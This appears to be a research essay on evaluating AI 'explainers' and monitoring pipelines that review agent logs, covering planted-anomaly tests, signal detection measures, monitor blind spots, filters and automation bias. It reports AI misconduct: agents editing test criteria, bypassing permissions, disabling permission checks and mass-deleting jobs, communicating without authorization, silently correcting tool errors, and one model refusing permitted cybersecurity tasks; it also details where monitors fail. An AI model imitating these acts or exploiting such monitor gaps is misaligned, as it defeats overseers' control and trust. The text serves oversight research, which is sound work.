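The harmless version also catches an explainer that flags any edit to a test file without reading why the agent made it. Dong, Hu and colleagues built a similar safeguard into a test of whether models know when to act, in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026). They asked models whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room and in a dangerously wet one, then asked the same about a dehumidifier. The right answer depends on the room, so a model can't answer just from knowing what a humidifier does.

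The planted anomaly has to be real and the only difference. Editing one line by hand can leave contradictions elsewhere, such as timestamps that show the 0.01-second run lasting 40 seconds. Changing the agent's action in a working copy of the program, rerunning everything that follows, and confirming the result with code is safer. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), which rebuilds publicly reported incidents involving AI agents, uses code to check whether harm occurred. Models that reviewed the rebuilt incidents were less reliable and sent back 11 of 18 sound ones.

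Two benchmarks show ways to make the edits. *AURA-Eval* (2026) changes one source of risk in an agent's record and leaves the rest unchanged, and *BabelJudge* (2026) inserts defects such as a call to an undefined tool. They test agents and judges, but the same edits would work for explainers.

### Changing one factor at a time

Once the logs are ready, the researchers can vary what they tell the explainer and how they ask for its account. The table lists four factors that earlier evidence suggests could matter.

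| Factor | Baseline | Changed version | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior strength | The agent tampered in 1 of 10 past sessions | It tampered in 1 of 1,000 | Belief bias |
| Wording of the request | "Describe what the agent did" | "First list anything unexpected" | Recognizing an anomaly but not saying so |
| Attribution | Another model did the work | The explainer did the work | Leniency toward its own actions |
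| The agent's justification | Removed from the log | "These pass criteria look outdated" | Accepting the agent's account |

An explainer should read each version of a log in a fresh conversation, so that it can't compare them. With three versions of 100 logs, testing the baseline and four changes one at a time requires 1,500 accounts. This design would miss effects that appear only when changes are combined, such as a justification that affects an explainer's account only when the agent also has a good record. Testing every combination would take 4,800 accounts, which is feasible if a model does some of the scoring.

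The researchers should also write each instruction in several ways. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, moved models in five of six families from giving a stated base rate too little weight to giving it too much. The size of the effect depended on the wording. A test of prior strength that uses only one wording could mostly measure how a model reacts to that wording.

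### Four scores for each account

The researchers should score four steps separately: whether the explainer notices the anomaly, flags it, states a cause and includes it in the report. A single pass-or-fail score wouldn't show which step failed. Mao's categories of flagging, normalizing and mixed replies would cover only part of this.

Suppose an explainer flags 40 of the 100 planted anomalies in its reports. The researchers might find that the other 60 went missing as follows:

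- It never mentioned 10 of them.
- It mentioned 25 without calling them unusual.
- It called 13 unusual in its chain of thought, then gave them an unsupported harmless cause in the report.
- It called 12 unusual in its chain of thought, then left them out.

Shorter logs might recover some of the 10, and a longer report might recover some of the 12, but neither would recover many of the 13. The researchers can't fully separate these groups if they can't see the chain of thought.

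Researchers should score whether an explainer identifies an event's cause separately from whether it notices the event, because it can notice the event and still blame the wrong thing. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, noticed an odd word that Cetoli's program had inserted but blamed the user for it. Researchers who scored only noticing would count that as a success.

At least two people should score a sample of the accounts without knowing which request the explainer received. Planted anomalies make scoring easier because the scorers know which line of the log to look for.

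### Better judgment or a lower threshold

Suppose the researchers now ask explainers to list anything unexpected first, and the number of anomalies they flag doubles. The explainers may have become better at telling anomalies from harmless events, or they may just be flagging more of everything. Signal detection theory distinguishes these possibilities by measuring sensitivity separately from the criterion.

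Let H be the hit rate, the share of planted anomalies that an explainer flags, and F the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless oddities that it flags. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give these formulas for sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the explainer cannot distinguish anomalies from harmless oddities, and higher values mean it separates them better. The explainer leans toward not flagging when c is positive and toward flagging when c is negative.

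| Request (invented results) | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral description | 0.40 | 0.02 | −0.25 | −2.05 | 1.80 | 1.15 |
| Anything unexpected first | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.84 | −1.04 | 1.88 | 0.10 |

The second request mainly lowers the threshold for flagging. If d′ had stayed at 1.80 while false alarms rose to 15%, the hit rate would have reached about 78%, so better discrimination accounts for only about 2 points of the 40-point gain. A request that raised hits to 80% and kept false alarms at 2% would give a d′ of about 2.9.

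The overseer may still need a lower threshold. With it, the explainer finds twice as many anomalies but raises over seven times as many false alarms, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how long each alarm takes to check. But the overseer shouldn't conclude that the explainer has become better at telling anomalies from normal behavior.

Small samples make d′ unreliable when false alarms are rare. With 100 harmless logs, a rate of 2% means two false alarms. If there had been only one, d′ for the neutral request would have been 2.07 instead of 1.80, a change three times as large as the difference between the two requests. With no false alarms, z(F) is infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of logs of each kind, before calculating the rates.

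The formulas also assume that the explainer's suspicion is normally distributed for both anomalous and harmless logs, with the same spread. If it isn't, d′ can change just because the threshold moved. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that this assumption can be tested with ratings but not with yes-or-no answers. The researchers could therefore ask the explainer to rate its suspicion from 1 to 6, calculate H and F at each possible cutoff, and check whether the results fit the assumption.

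### Evidence that instructions mostly move the threshold

The invented numbers follow a pattern that researchers have found in real models. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under different instructions and counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit. All 13 refused more readily when told to prioritize refusing than when told to prioritize answering, and the average c fell from 0.55 to 0.30. Clearer instructions also lowered c, but left d′ between 2.35 and 2.41. In *Represented but misread*, changes designed to shift response bias moved the criterion in all 14 usable comparisons, but d′ in only 3.

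Gupta and Tanwisuth's results are a reason to expect that rewording the request will mostly change how often an explainer flags something. But they tested whether models refuse requests, which is a different task from explaining a log, and they tested the three strongest models on only 28 to 30 requests each.

Mistaking a changed criterion for a decline in sensitivity, or the reverse, leads to the wrong fix. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as their shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a changed criterion, so remedies for declining sensitivity would fail. Accuracy alone doesn't show which problem is present. Dong and colleagues found two models with almost the same accuracy at deciding when to call a tool, 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely called it even when it should have, and the other called it most of the time.

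Dong and colleagues also warn that c depends on the mix of examples in a benchmark. An explainer's c of 1.15 applies only to the anomalies and harmless oddities in this benchmark, and one with subtler anomalies would give a different value.

### Explaining behavior that nobody planted

Researchers know the cause of an anomaly they planted. When a model does something strange on its own, nobody knows the cause, so nobody can grade an explanation by comparing it with the truth. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, graded explanations by whether they help predict what the model would do if the prompt were different. Their automated pipeline has four steps:

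1. The model under study answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and picks out unexpected behavior that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behavior in a single answer.
3. An agent edits the prompt to test a possible cause and collects 30 new answers, and another model counts how many show the behavior. The agent runs about 10 to 15 such experiments, including some that test rival causes.
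4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers keep only the well-supported ones.

The second step took the most human effort. Given only a written rubric, the model picked dull and repetitive behavior, so the researchers reviewed its choices many times and added examples.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns 2 to 11. Gemma said it returns 2 to 9. It gave the wrong kind of range in 26 of 30 answers, often after working through the arithmetic correctly. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Showing the function on its own made little difference, and adding a comment that explained what the parameters did only reduced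 the error rate from 87% to 73%. The familiar names seem to have influenced Gemma more than the code did, much as familiar gene names had more influence than the data in Zhang and Li's study.

In another case, which resembles the stockings experiment, Qwen3 8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14, and it always included *Phineas and Ferb*, which came first. The reason given in its chain of thought was the show's popularity. When the agent moved the show to the end of the list, Qwen chose it in 4 of 30 answers.

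### Why the interpretability tools did not help

Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a particular behavior. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. The false claims were plausible, because the agent had considered each edit worth testing.

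A predictor model then read the original session and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Some predictors could also use a tool that reads activations: an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. The table shows the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the probability that the predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance.

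| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the three tools worked better than reading the transcript, and two made Gemini perform clearly worse. The researchers also found no benefit with Qwen3 8B, with more tool calls, or after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts. They had helped develop two of the tools, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

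The predictors did use the tools' output. In one case, Gemma called a Twitch tool with the channel name "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a different tool's default setting. The autoencoder's explanations mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default would have no effect. Without the explanations, the predictor had leaned slightly toward the right answer.

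The tools' explanations usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, which were already in the transcript. They almost never included the claim that this part of the prompt caused the behavior. The autoencoder's explanations included the causal link for 3 of 479 true claims.

The tools also made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. With the autoencoder, its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. If predicting an effect counts as flagging, the extra evidence mostly raised Opus's threshold for flagging (c rose from 0.02 to 0.27) and barely changed its ability to tell true claims from false ones (d′ fell from 1.26 to 1.21).

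Tools might still suggest causes that nobody had thought of. To check, the researchers took four behaviors that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had explained with autoencoders and asked older Claude models to guess the causes from descriptions that left them out. For each behavior, the models' first three guesses included the published cause at least 60% of the time. For the rigged code tool described earlier, their first guess was always that the model had trusted its own calculation. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have made the guesses easier. But an overseer who sees a surprising explanation from a tool should ask whether a model could have guessed it without the tool.

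### Reassurance that depends on an untested cause

Anthropic uses such tools in its safety reports, where there is usually no way to check the answer. Karvonen and colleagues cite a report that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions had it considered doing so illegitimate, and reading activations provides limited evidence of that. The researchers recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive unless an experiment supports them. Anthropic's replays of the PyPI incident were such an experiment, and suggested that Claude Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation could not fully explain its attack.

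The negative result has limits. Most of the behaviors were simple, such as coding mistakes, and the tools might do better on more sophisticated ones, such as fooling a grader. The predictors also couldn't run their own experiments, because that would have given them the answer. An overseer who can run the observed system again should usually do so, since a full investigation cost only about $2.

### Training models to predict their own behavior

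Karvonen and colleagues also used the experiments as training data. They showed a model one of its own sessions, described an edit, and trained it to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the edit would change its behavior. Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B both improved on new cases and reached roughly the level of Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same sessions.

The improvement carried over to a task that the researchers had not trained the models on. They asked each model whether removing a hint, such as the user's own opinion, would change its answer. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered "Yes" every time when the hint was an opinion, so its hit rate and false-alarm rate were both 100%. After training, the rates were 82% and 9%, so it had become better at telling when the opinion affected its answer. The larger model answered "Yes" too rarely. Even after training, it reported the influence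 of an opinion in only 11% of the cases where there was one, though it raised no false alarms.

This does not show that the models learned to introspect. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen's behavior as well as Qwen did. Both had probably learned what Qwen tends to do.

Training models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weaker reader models predict the effects of edits, but stronger readers did worse with them than with the session alone. The explanations were specific and confident but often wrong. Developers who train explainers to name causes could run into the same problem, so they should test whether the explanations help a capable reader before giving them to an overseer.

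### Answers that a model already knew

An explainer can also pass a test because it has memorized the answer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent that runs experiments on a language model's components and explains what each one does. When they compared its explanations with six published analyses, the agent seemed competitive with the human experts.

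One analysis examined how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the agent, about this analysis, it listed the components and their roles from memory, without running any experiments. During the test, it had not mentioned recognizing the task, and it had made mistakes. An imperfect score is therefore no evidence that a model is working from the data. For another task, it guessed a mechanism close to the published one.

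To find out how much the agent relied on its experiments, the researchers mixed scrambled results into the real ones. Its accuracy hardly changed until more than 70% of the results were scrambled, then dropped sharply. The agent was therefore using the evidence to some extent, but the researchers could not tell whether it stayed accurate with less scrambling because of memory or because of skill at reading noisy data.

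The published answers were not always right either. Experts had labeled one component a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token (a word or part of a word) just before the current one. In a broader sample, it attended most to that token only 42% of the time. Haklay and colleagues propose a check that needs no expert answer, in which researchers swap the parameters of two components that supposedly do the same job and see whether the model's output stays the same.

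In a planted-anomaly test, an explainer may flag an anomaly copied from a famous incident because it has read about that incident. Researchers can check for this by giving the explainer only the task description and asking what went wrong, or by scrambling the log. If the explainer still names the planted anomaly, it didn't get the answer from the evidence.

### Scoring rules that miss what happened

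Automatic scoring can hide anomalies too. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong result 15% of the time. They then checked the programs that label agents' logs, including one that counted an agent as verifying a result if it repeated the calculation.

In one session, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and Claude Opus 4.8 used 6 in its next step without mentioning the difference. The final answer was correct, so a score based on answers would record a success, and the verification label would record only that the agent had not checked. An overseer could not learn from either that the calculator was broken. Among cases where the log showed which value the agent had used, 10% to 85% were silent corrections like this one, depending on the model. These shares are approximate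 because the detection rule looked for key phrases and missed some cases.

The program's verification label was unreliable even at identifying verification. It matched a human reviewer's judgment in 67 of 81 sessions, but most sessions contained no verification, which made agreement easier. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement. In most of the disagreements, the program had credited an agent with checking when it had only repeated a calculation, for example because it was stuck in a loop. Two people who labeled other sessions without seeing the program's answers agreed with each other no better than the program and the reviewer did.

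A rule that searches explainers' reports for the word "unexpected" would miss "the tests can't have run" and would count "nothing unexpected happened" as a flag. Adeniji and colleagues recommend keeping the evidence behind each label and recording when a question doesn't apply. For example, the question of whether an explainer overlooked an anomaly doesn't apply if a length limit cut off the part of the log that contained it.

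In their second task, agents had to look up the energies of molecules, which they couldn't calculate themselves, and they used 681 of 702 wrong values. They also used 63% of the calculator's wrong results, up from 11% in arithmetic, though the size of the errors differed too. An explainer might likewise flag a wrong sum but accept a wrong measurement, so researchers should plant both kinds of anomaly and report the results separately.

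### Whether planted anomalies resemble real ones

The test's greatest weakness is that researchers choose the anomalies. They will tend to plant anomalies they can imagine and verify, such as an impossible run time. An explainer could flag all of these and still normalize a slow change across 50 sessions, or a fault no one has seen before.

Anomalies planted in logs to test an explainer could be unusually easy to spot, as trained-in behavior may be for interpretability tools. Tools that read a model's activations had helped auditors find behavior that researchers trained into models, but they didn't help with the natural behavior that Karvonen and colleagues studied. Karvonen's team suggests that trained-in behavior often leaves something in the activations that is absent from the prompt, such as a secret word. Natural behavior usually comes from an ordinary feature of the prompt, so nothing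 in the activations stands out.

Building tests from real incidents would help. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* reports that most harm from agents outside the laboratory involved no attacker, and recommends that benchmarks include such cases and name the incident behind each one. But public reports seldom include the system's instructions or the tool output that came before the harmful action, so researchers have to fill in much of the log. People also report only the incidents they notice, so an anomaly that an explainer successfully normalized might never be reported.

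An explainer may also behave better because it recognizes a test, as Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes seemed to in Anthropic's audits. A crude anomaly in the log of an otherwise tidy session could reveal that it is a test.

Researchers can check how well results on planted anomalies carry over to real ones by collecting a few dozen real anomalies that people found by reading logs in full, then seeing whether the explainers that do best on the planted anomalies also do best on these. Dong and colleagues made a comparison like this. Their ranking of models by sensitivity agreed with three of four outside benchmarks, but the criterion did not carry over consistently. If explainers behave similarly, a planted-anomaly test could help an overseer choose between two explainers but would not predict how many real anomalies either one would flag.

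## What happens to anomalies in an oversight pipeline, and what can be changed

An explainer is often one step in a longer process. A company might have one model summarize each session, a second model judge the summaries, and a filter discard flags that look like false alarms, so a person reads only what remains. That person can act on an anomaly only if every earlier step has passed it on.

### From the log to a decision

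Suppose 100 sessions each contain an anomaly like the edited test file and 0.01-second run in the invented example. The pass rates in the table are also invented. Each is the share of anomalies that survive a step, out of those that reached it.

| Step | What has to happen | Pass rate | Anomalies left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | The summary mentions the edit or the run time | 0.8 | 80 |
| Monitor | The monitor flags the summary | 0.5 | 40 |
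| Filter | The filter keeps the flag | 0.7 | 28 |
| Human review | The reviewer decides that the session needs action | 0.9 | 25 |

Multiplying the four rates gives 0.252, so about 25% of the anomalies lead to a decision. The reviewer gets nine out of ten cases right and has no reason to suspect a problem, because 72 of the 100 anomalies never reach the reviewer. A perfect reviewer would raise the number that lead to a decision only from 25 to 28, while a perfect monitor would raise it to 50.

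The rates also depend on one another, because each step works from the wording produced by the one before. Suppose the monitor flags 70% of summaries that describe the edit plainly but only 10% of those that call it a fix. If a third of the surviving summaries call it a fix, the monitor flags 50% overall. The company would probably blame the monitor, but plainer summaries alone would raise the final share from 25% to 35%.

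### Sessions that no monitor reads

Some anomalies never reach the first step because no monitor reads the session. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a monitor that read 25% of the exchanges in which agents running on its most common internal software took actions, and 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use. If a session has 20 exchanges and each is selected independently, the monitor will read at least one 99.7% of the time at the higher rate and about 4% at the lower one.

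*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on a later report from the company, describes an incident involving an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but acknowledges that it can't confirm this without a record. In September, Anthropic wrote that it had put more thorough monitoring in place.

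### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose

Outsiders can't work out the equivalent of the 25% figure for a real company, according to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 assessment by the AI governance research group GovAI. Offline monitors read agents' sessions afterward instead of blocking actions as they happen. As far as GovAI knows, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published anything about how they monitor their internal agents this way. Both test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions that a misaligned model might take.

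Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how often the transcripts reach a human reviewer. Later filters can discard a flagged transcript, so the published figure covers the monitor's 0.5 but not the filter's 0.7. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees flagged independently. GovAI points out that this means little if employees catch only obvious misbehavior. If employees and the monitor both mistook an anomaly for ordinary work, the miss wouldn't lower the monitor's reported catch rate.

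GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of outputs they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay before detection. Multiplying the three shares would give a rough end-to-end escalation rate, provided the synthetic attacks resemble real ones, which GovAI also recommends.

The risk report on Mythos Preview describes a small test of the stage that filters the monitor's flags. Anthropic inserted five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day's traffic, and the filtering stage passed four of them on to researchers. Five transcripts are too few to conclude much from, because a filter that passed only half of such transcripts would still pass at least four out of five about 19% of the time. The same stage discards 95% of the monitor's flags, and Anthropic regularly updates its filters without measuring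 how many real cases the new version discards.

Anthropic also describes two incidents in which Mythos Preview mistakenly deleted large numbers of cluster jobs. The monitor flagged both, but the filtering stage did not pass them on, probably because it prioritizes more dangerous behavior. The filter may have ranked the deletions as less urgent without treating them as expected, so this isn't necessarily normalizing. Still, the researchers didn't learn about the deletions through the pipeline. If the filter recorded why it discarded each flag, a company could tell which flags were dropped as low priority and which were dropped because of unsupported reassurance.

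### Why a second explainer may add little

A company could add a second monitor and flag whatever either one flags. If each misses half of the anomalies and their misses are independent, together they will miss only a quarter. This would raise the pass rate at that step from 0.5 to 0.75 and the share of anomalies that reach a decision from 25% to 38%. But if the second monitor misses 90% of what the first one misses, the pass rate would rise only to 0.55 and the share that reach a decision only to 28%.

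Models from the same family have similar training, so they probably find many of the same things ordinary, but there is little direct evidence of how often they miss the same anomalies. The closest case is in *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026), which describes a benchmark for testing whether monitors notice when an assistant gives one customer another customer's data. In some versions, the right value and the leaked one were supposed to be indistinguishable. Two frontier models checked all 40 parts of the benchmark and certified them as sound, and their agreement looked like confirmation. But when Xu counted, the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, which would happen by chance about 3 times in 100,000. Correcting this flaw, which both models had missed, overturned three of Xu's findings.

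Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent errors either. In Zhang and Li's study of altered datasets, a Claude judge and a GPT judge both favored the outdated answer because both had received the same answer key. Two monitors that read the same misleading summary could fail in the same way. A second explainer is likely to add more if it has different information, such as the raw log. In the invented pipeline, the raw log would also let it catch some of the 20 anomalies that the summary dropped.

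Anthropic has tested whether Claude models working as monitors would deliberately cover for one another. It found no sign of this in a few small tests, most of which another Claude model graded. These tests don't rule out shared blind spots, which don't require any cooperation.

### Dangerous actions after long stretches of harmless activity

Monitors also miss more dangerous actions in long sessions. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 as monitors on sessions in which a coding agent does something subtly dangerous. The models missed the action 2 to 30 times more often when it came after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity than when it came without that activity.

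The models did worst when the dangerous action was in the middle of a session. Reminding them after every tool call to look for dangerous actions helped with obvious attacks, but not with subtle ones that had long stretches of harmless activity before and after. Running the monitor at several points during a session also helped, because the action was then more recent, but each extra run costs money.

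Anthropic saw a similar decline on 20 difficult transcripts. A monitor that wrote a chain of thought caught 87% of the attacks in the original transcripts, 63% with 200,000 harmless tokens added before them, and 32% with another 200,000 added after. Without a chain of thought, its catch rate fell from 90% to 5%. Anthropic notes that the longest version is less like Anthropic's real setup, where the monitor reads the same session many times. The effect also varies with the material. On a set of Anthropic's own test cases, the monitor with a chain of thought caught 87% with either 200,000 or 400,000 extra tokens.

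These monitors gave verdicts without explanations, so a miss could mean that the model overlooked the action or read it and considered it acceptable. Splitting the log might help with overlooked actions, but it can also separate the evidence. If the 40-second test run and the 0.01-second run end up in different pieces, an explainer that reads only one piece can't compare them. Adding a short list of normal values, such as the usual run time, to each piece might solve this.

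### What large transcript reviews found

The UK AI Security Institute reviewed 6,390 transcripts in which nine models each attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times. Its researchers first read a sample of failed attempts and noticed that one model often refused the task. They then looked at the length of every transcript. About 30% of that model's transcripts were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in those transcripts were refusals.

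These attempts counted as failures in the scores, and failures are unremarkable on hard tasks. But a model that won't attempt a task may still be able to do it, so the scores couldn't support claims about what the model was able to do. The institute also had a language model label some of the messages and didn't check the labels. Its main finding doesn't depend on them, because message counts and a keyword search also show the refusals.

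Anthropic's search for cases in which its models had reached the real internet was much larger. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, using an agent to search for the relevant ones, and disclosed three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed any. This second scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

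Finding the known incidents again is a useful check, but there were only four, all involving break-ins, so it doesn't show how many subtler cases Claude read and passed over. To find that out, people have to read some transcripts that no model selected. When Anthropic checked the models that monitored and scored Mythos Preview, researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of which they chose at random or by other methods that don't depend on a model's scores. They didn't find many important misses, though Anthropic gives no rate. Anthropic also read some of the monitors' reasoning and believes that they report what they notice.

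Transcripts whose problems are already known would make such checks easier. METR's *MALT* (2025) is a public set of 10,919 labeled agent transcripts. METR released it because the accuracy of monitors was hard to measure without such data. Researchers could ask explainers to describe these sessions and see which labeled problems the descriptions leave out.

Another review shows how one label can account for many of a monitor's flags. For nearly a year, Anthropic's filters for dangerous biological content were off for outside contractors, and the same setting stopped the system from recording flags. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the chats for harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but 757 belonged to Anthropic's own staff, who used the same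 system. All but 62 of the other 440 came from red-teaming, in which people try to misuse a model to test it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* reports no evidence of concerning misuse in those 62.

"Red-teaming" was a good explanation for most of those 440 flags. But Anthropic acknowledged that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job with one of its contractors, and that a red-teaming role would have given them the access. A reviewer who cleared every transcript labeled "red-teaming" would have cleared that person's transcripts too.

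### The person who reads the account

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking it. It can lead people to follow bad advice, or to overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. An explainer that normalizes an anomaly could cause either error.

Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment in which Rigissa Megalokonomou and two colleagues showed more than 1,300 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong grade. They told some teachers that the grade came from a fellow teacher and others that it came from an AI system. When the grade was too harsh, teachers were much less likely to correct it if they believed it came from an AI. This widened what the researchers call the grading fairness gap by 22%. When the grade was too lenient, the stated source made little difference.

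The result doesn't apply directly to explainers. A reassuring account of an agent's work is more like a lenient grade than a harsh one, and the teachers trusted a lenient AI no more than a lenient colleague. So the experiment gives no reason to expect overseers to accept reassurance more readily from an AI than from a person. But the teachers could see the student's work, whereas an overseer who reads only a summary has nothing to check it against.

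Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. If the same is true of people who oversee AI, choosing them for their technical confidence won't protect a company from automation bias.

People can also see an anomaly themselves and still fail to act on it. In a letter to Anthropic, US Representative Greg Casar cites an OpenAI report acknowledging that an internal team saw models communicating without authorization as early as late May, but that the significance of this "was not escalated". A company that measured only whether its staff had seen the evidence would have counted this as a success.

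### Two hundred false flags

Real anomalies are rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 records contain a real anomaly and the monitor wrongly flags 2% of the rest, or about 200 records. With the invented pass rates, only 4 of the real anomalies make it into the summary and are then flagged by the monitor, so about 2% of the flags mark real anomalies.

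Anthropic's researchers manually review about 50 sessions a week. At that pace, reviewing 204 flags would take about a month. If reviewers had time for only 50, chosen at random, they would see about one real anomaly. If a filter first removed 95% of the false flags and 30% of the real ones, about 10 false flags and 3 real ones would remain, and the reviewers could read them all. The filter would discard about one real anomaly, but the reviewers would still see about three times as many as in the random sample.

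Making the monitor more sensitive can reduce the number of real anomalies that reviewers see. If it flagged 6 of the real anomalies instead of 4 but its false-alarm rate doubled to 4%, it would produce about 406 flags. Reviewers who read 50 of them at random would see 0.7 real anomalies on average, down from 1. Therefore, a remedy that makes explainers flag more needs better filtering, more reviewers or a good way to rank the flags.

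### Comparing six remedies

Each remedy in the table has some evidence behind it, but none of the tests used an explainer writing an account for an overseer, so the remedies' benefit to explainers is inferred.

| Remedy | Closest evidence | What researchers tested | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| List deviations before explaining | Naming what to check raised accuracy from 59% to 84% (Xu) | Monitors given a specific check, not an open list | More false alarms |
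| Quote raw evidence beside the account | Telling models to use only listed evidence reduced overreach (Zhu and colleagues) | Explanations of sensor data, without a separate test of quoting | More to read |
| Allow "unexplained" as an answer | Agents chose "insufficient" in 57% of runs with key data missing, and never on the original data (Zhang and Li) | AI scientists answering multiple-choice questions | Follow-up work |
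| Judge behavior without its justification | Flagged actions rose from about 1% to 50% (Anthropic) | A monitor on one harmful session | A second judgment, and more false alarms |
| Hide identifying labels | Agents followed reversed data in 93% of runs, up from 58% (Zhang and Li) | AI scientists on ten gene questions | Loss of useful context |
| Check random raw records by hand | Researchers found few important misses (Anthropic) | Existing practice, with no comparison group | Staff time |

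**Listing deviations.** In the easiest version of Xu's test, the leaked value was plainly the wrong kind of information. For example, an assistant gave "O+", a blood type, as a customer's delivery address. A 20-line program caught every case. Nine models, the strongest being GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, did only slightly better than guessing until Xu told them to check whether the value suited the field, which suggests they could make the check but mostly hadn't.

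A specific check finds only what someone thought to look for. In another of Xu's tests, monitors compared two runs of the same request. When they compared only the information the customer had asked for, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that information but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. When they flagged any difference, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of clean sessions. Asking an explainer to "list anything unexpected" could also flag many clean sessions, so a company might combine that request with a few specific checks and ask the explainer to rank what it finds.

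Asking what should have happened also has limits. When Xu told monitors to imagine a second run and compare it with the real one, they did no better than chance. They were right 90% of the time when Xu actually ran the request again and gave them a rule for comparing the results. If an explainer can't work out what to expect, the task is worth rerunning.

When an explainer quotes the log, a simple program can confirm that the quotation appears there, but not that the explainer chose the line that matters. It would be safer to have the program attach certain facts to every account, such as run times and changed files. The overseer would then see "0.01 seconds" next to "fixed the test configuration". This takes little effort, though it covers only facts that someone chose in advance. Overseers would also have to use the evidence. The teachers in the Monash experiment could see the student's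 work and still left some wrong grades in place.

**Letting explainers answer "unexplained"** is probably the easiest remedy to adopt, since it changes only their instructions. But an explainer that is confident in its account of why the agent edited the file won't call the edit unexplained. Someone also has to follow up on these answers. If explainers gave them for 5% of 10,000 sessions, the company would have 500 sessions to investigate.

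**Removing justifications and labels.** Both remedies remove information that can mislead an explainer but can also be correct. Without the "red-teaming" label, reviewers of the contractor chats would have had another 378 transcripts to explain. Judging each session twice, as suggested earlier for the agent's reasoning, would also work for labels, but it roughly doubles the effort that step requires.

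Having people read a random sample of raw records is the only remedy here that doesn't rely on a model to notice something first, but it is a slow way to find rare anomalies. If 10 of 10,000 records are anomalous, a random sample of 100 has about a 10% chance of including at least one. A 95% chance would require reading about 2,600 records.

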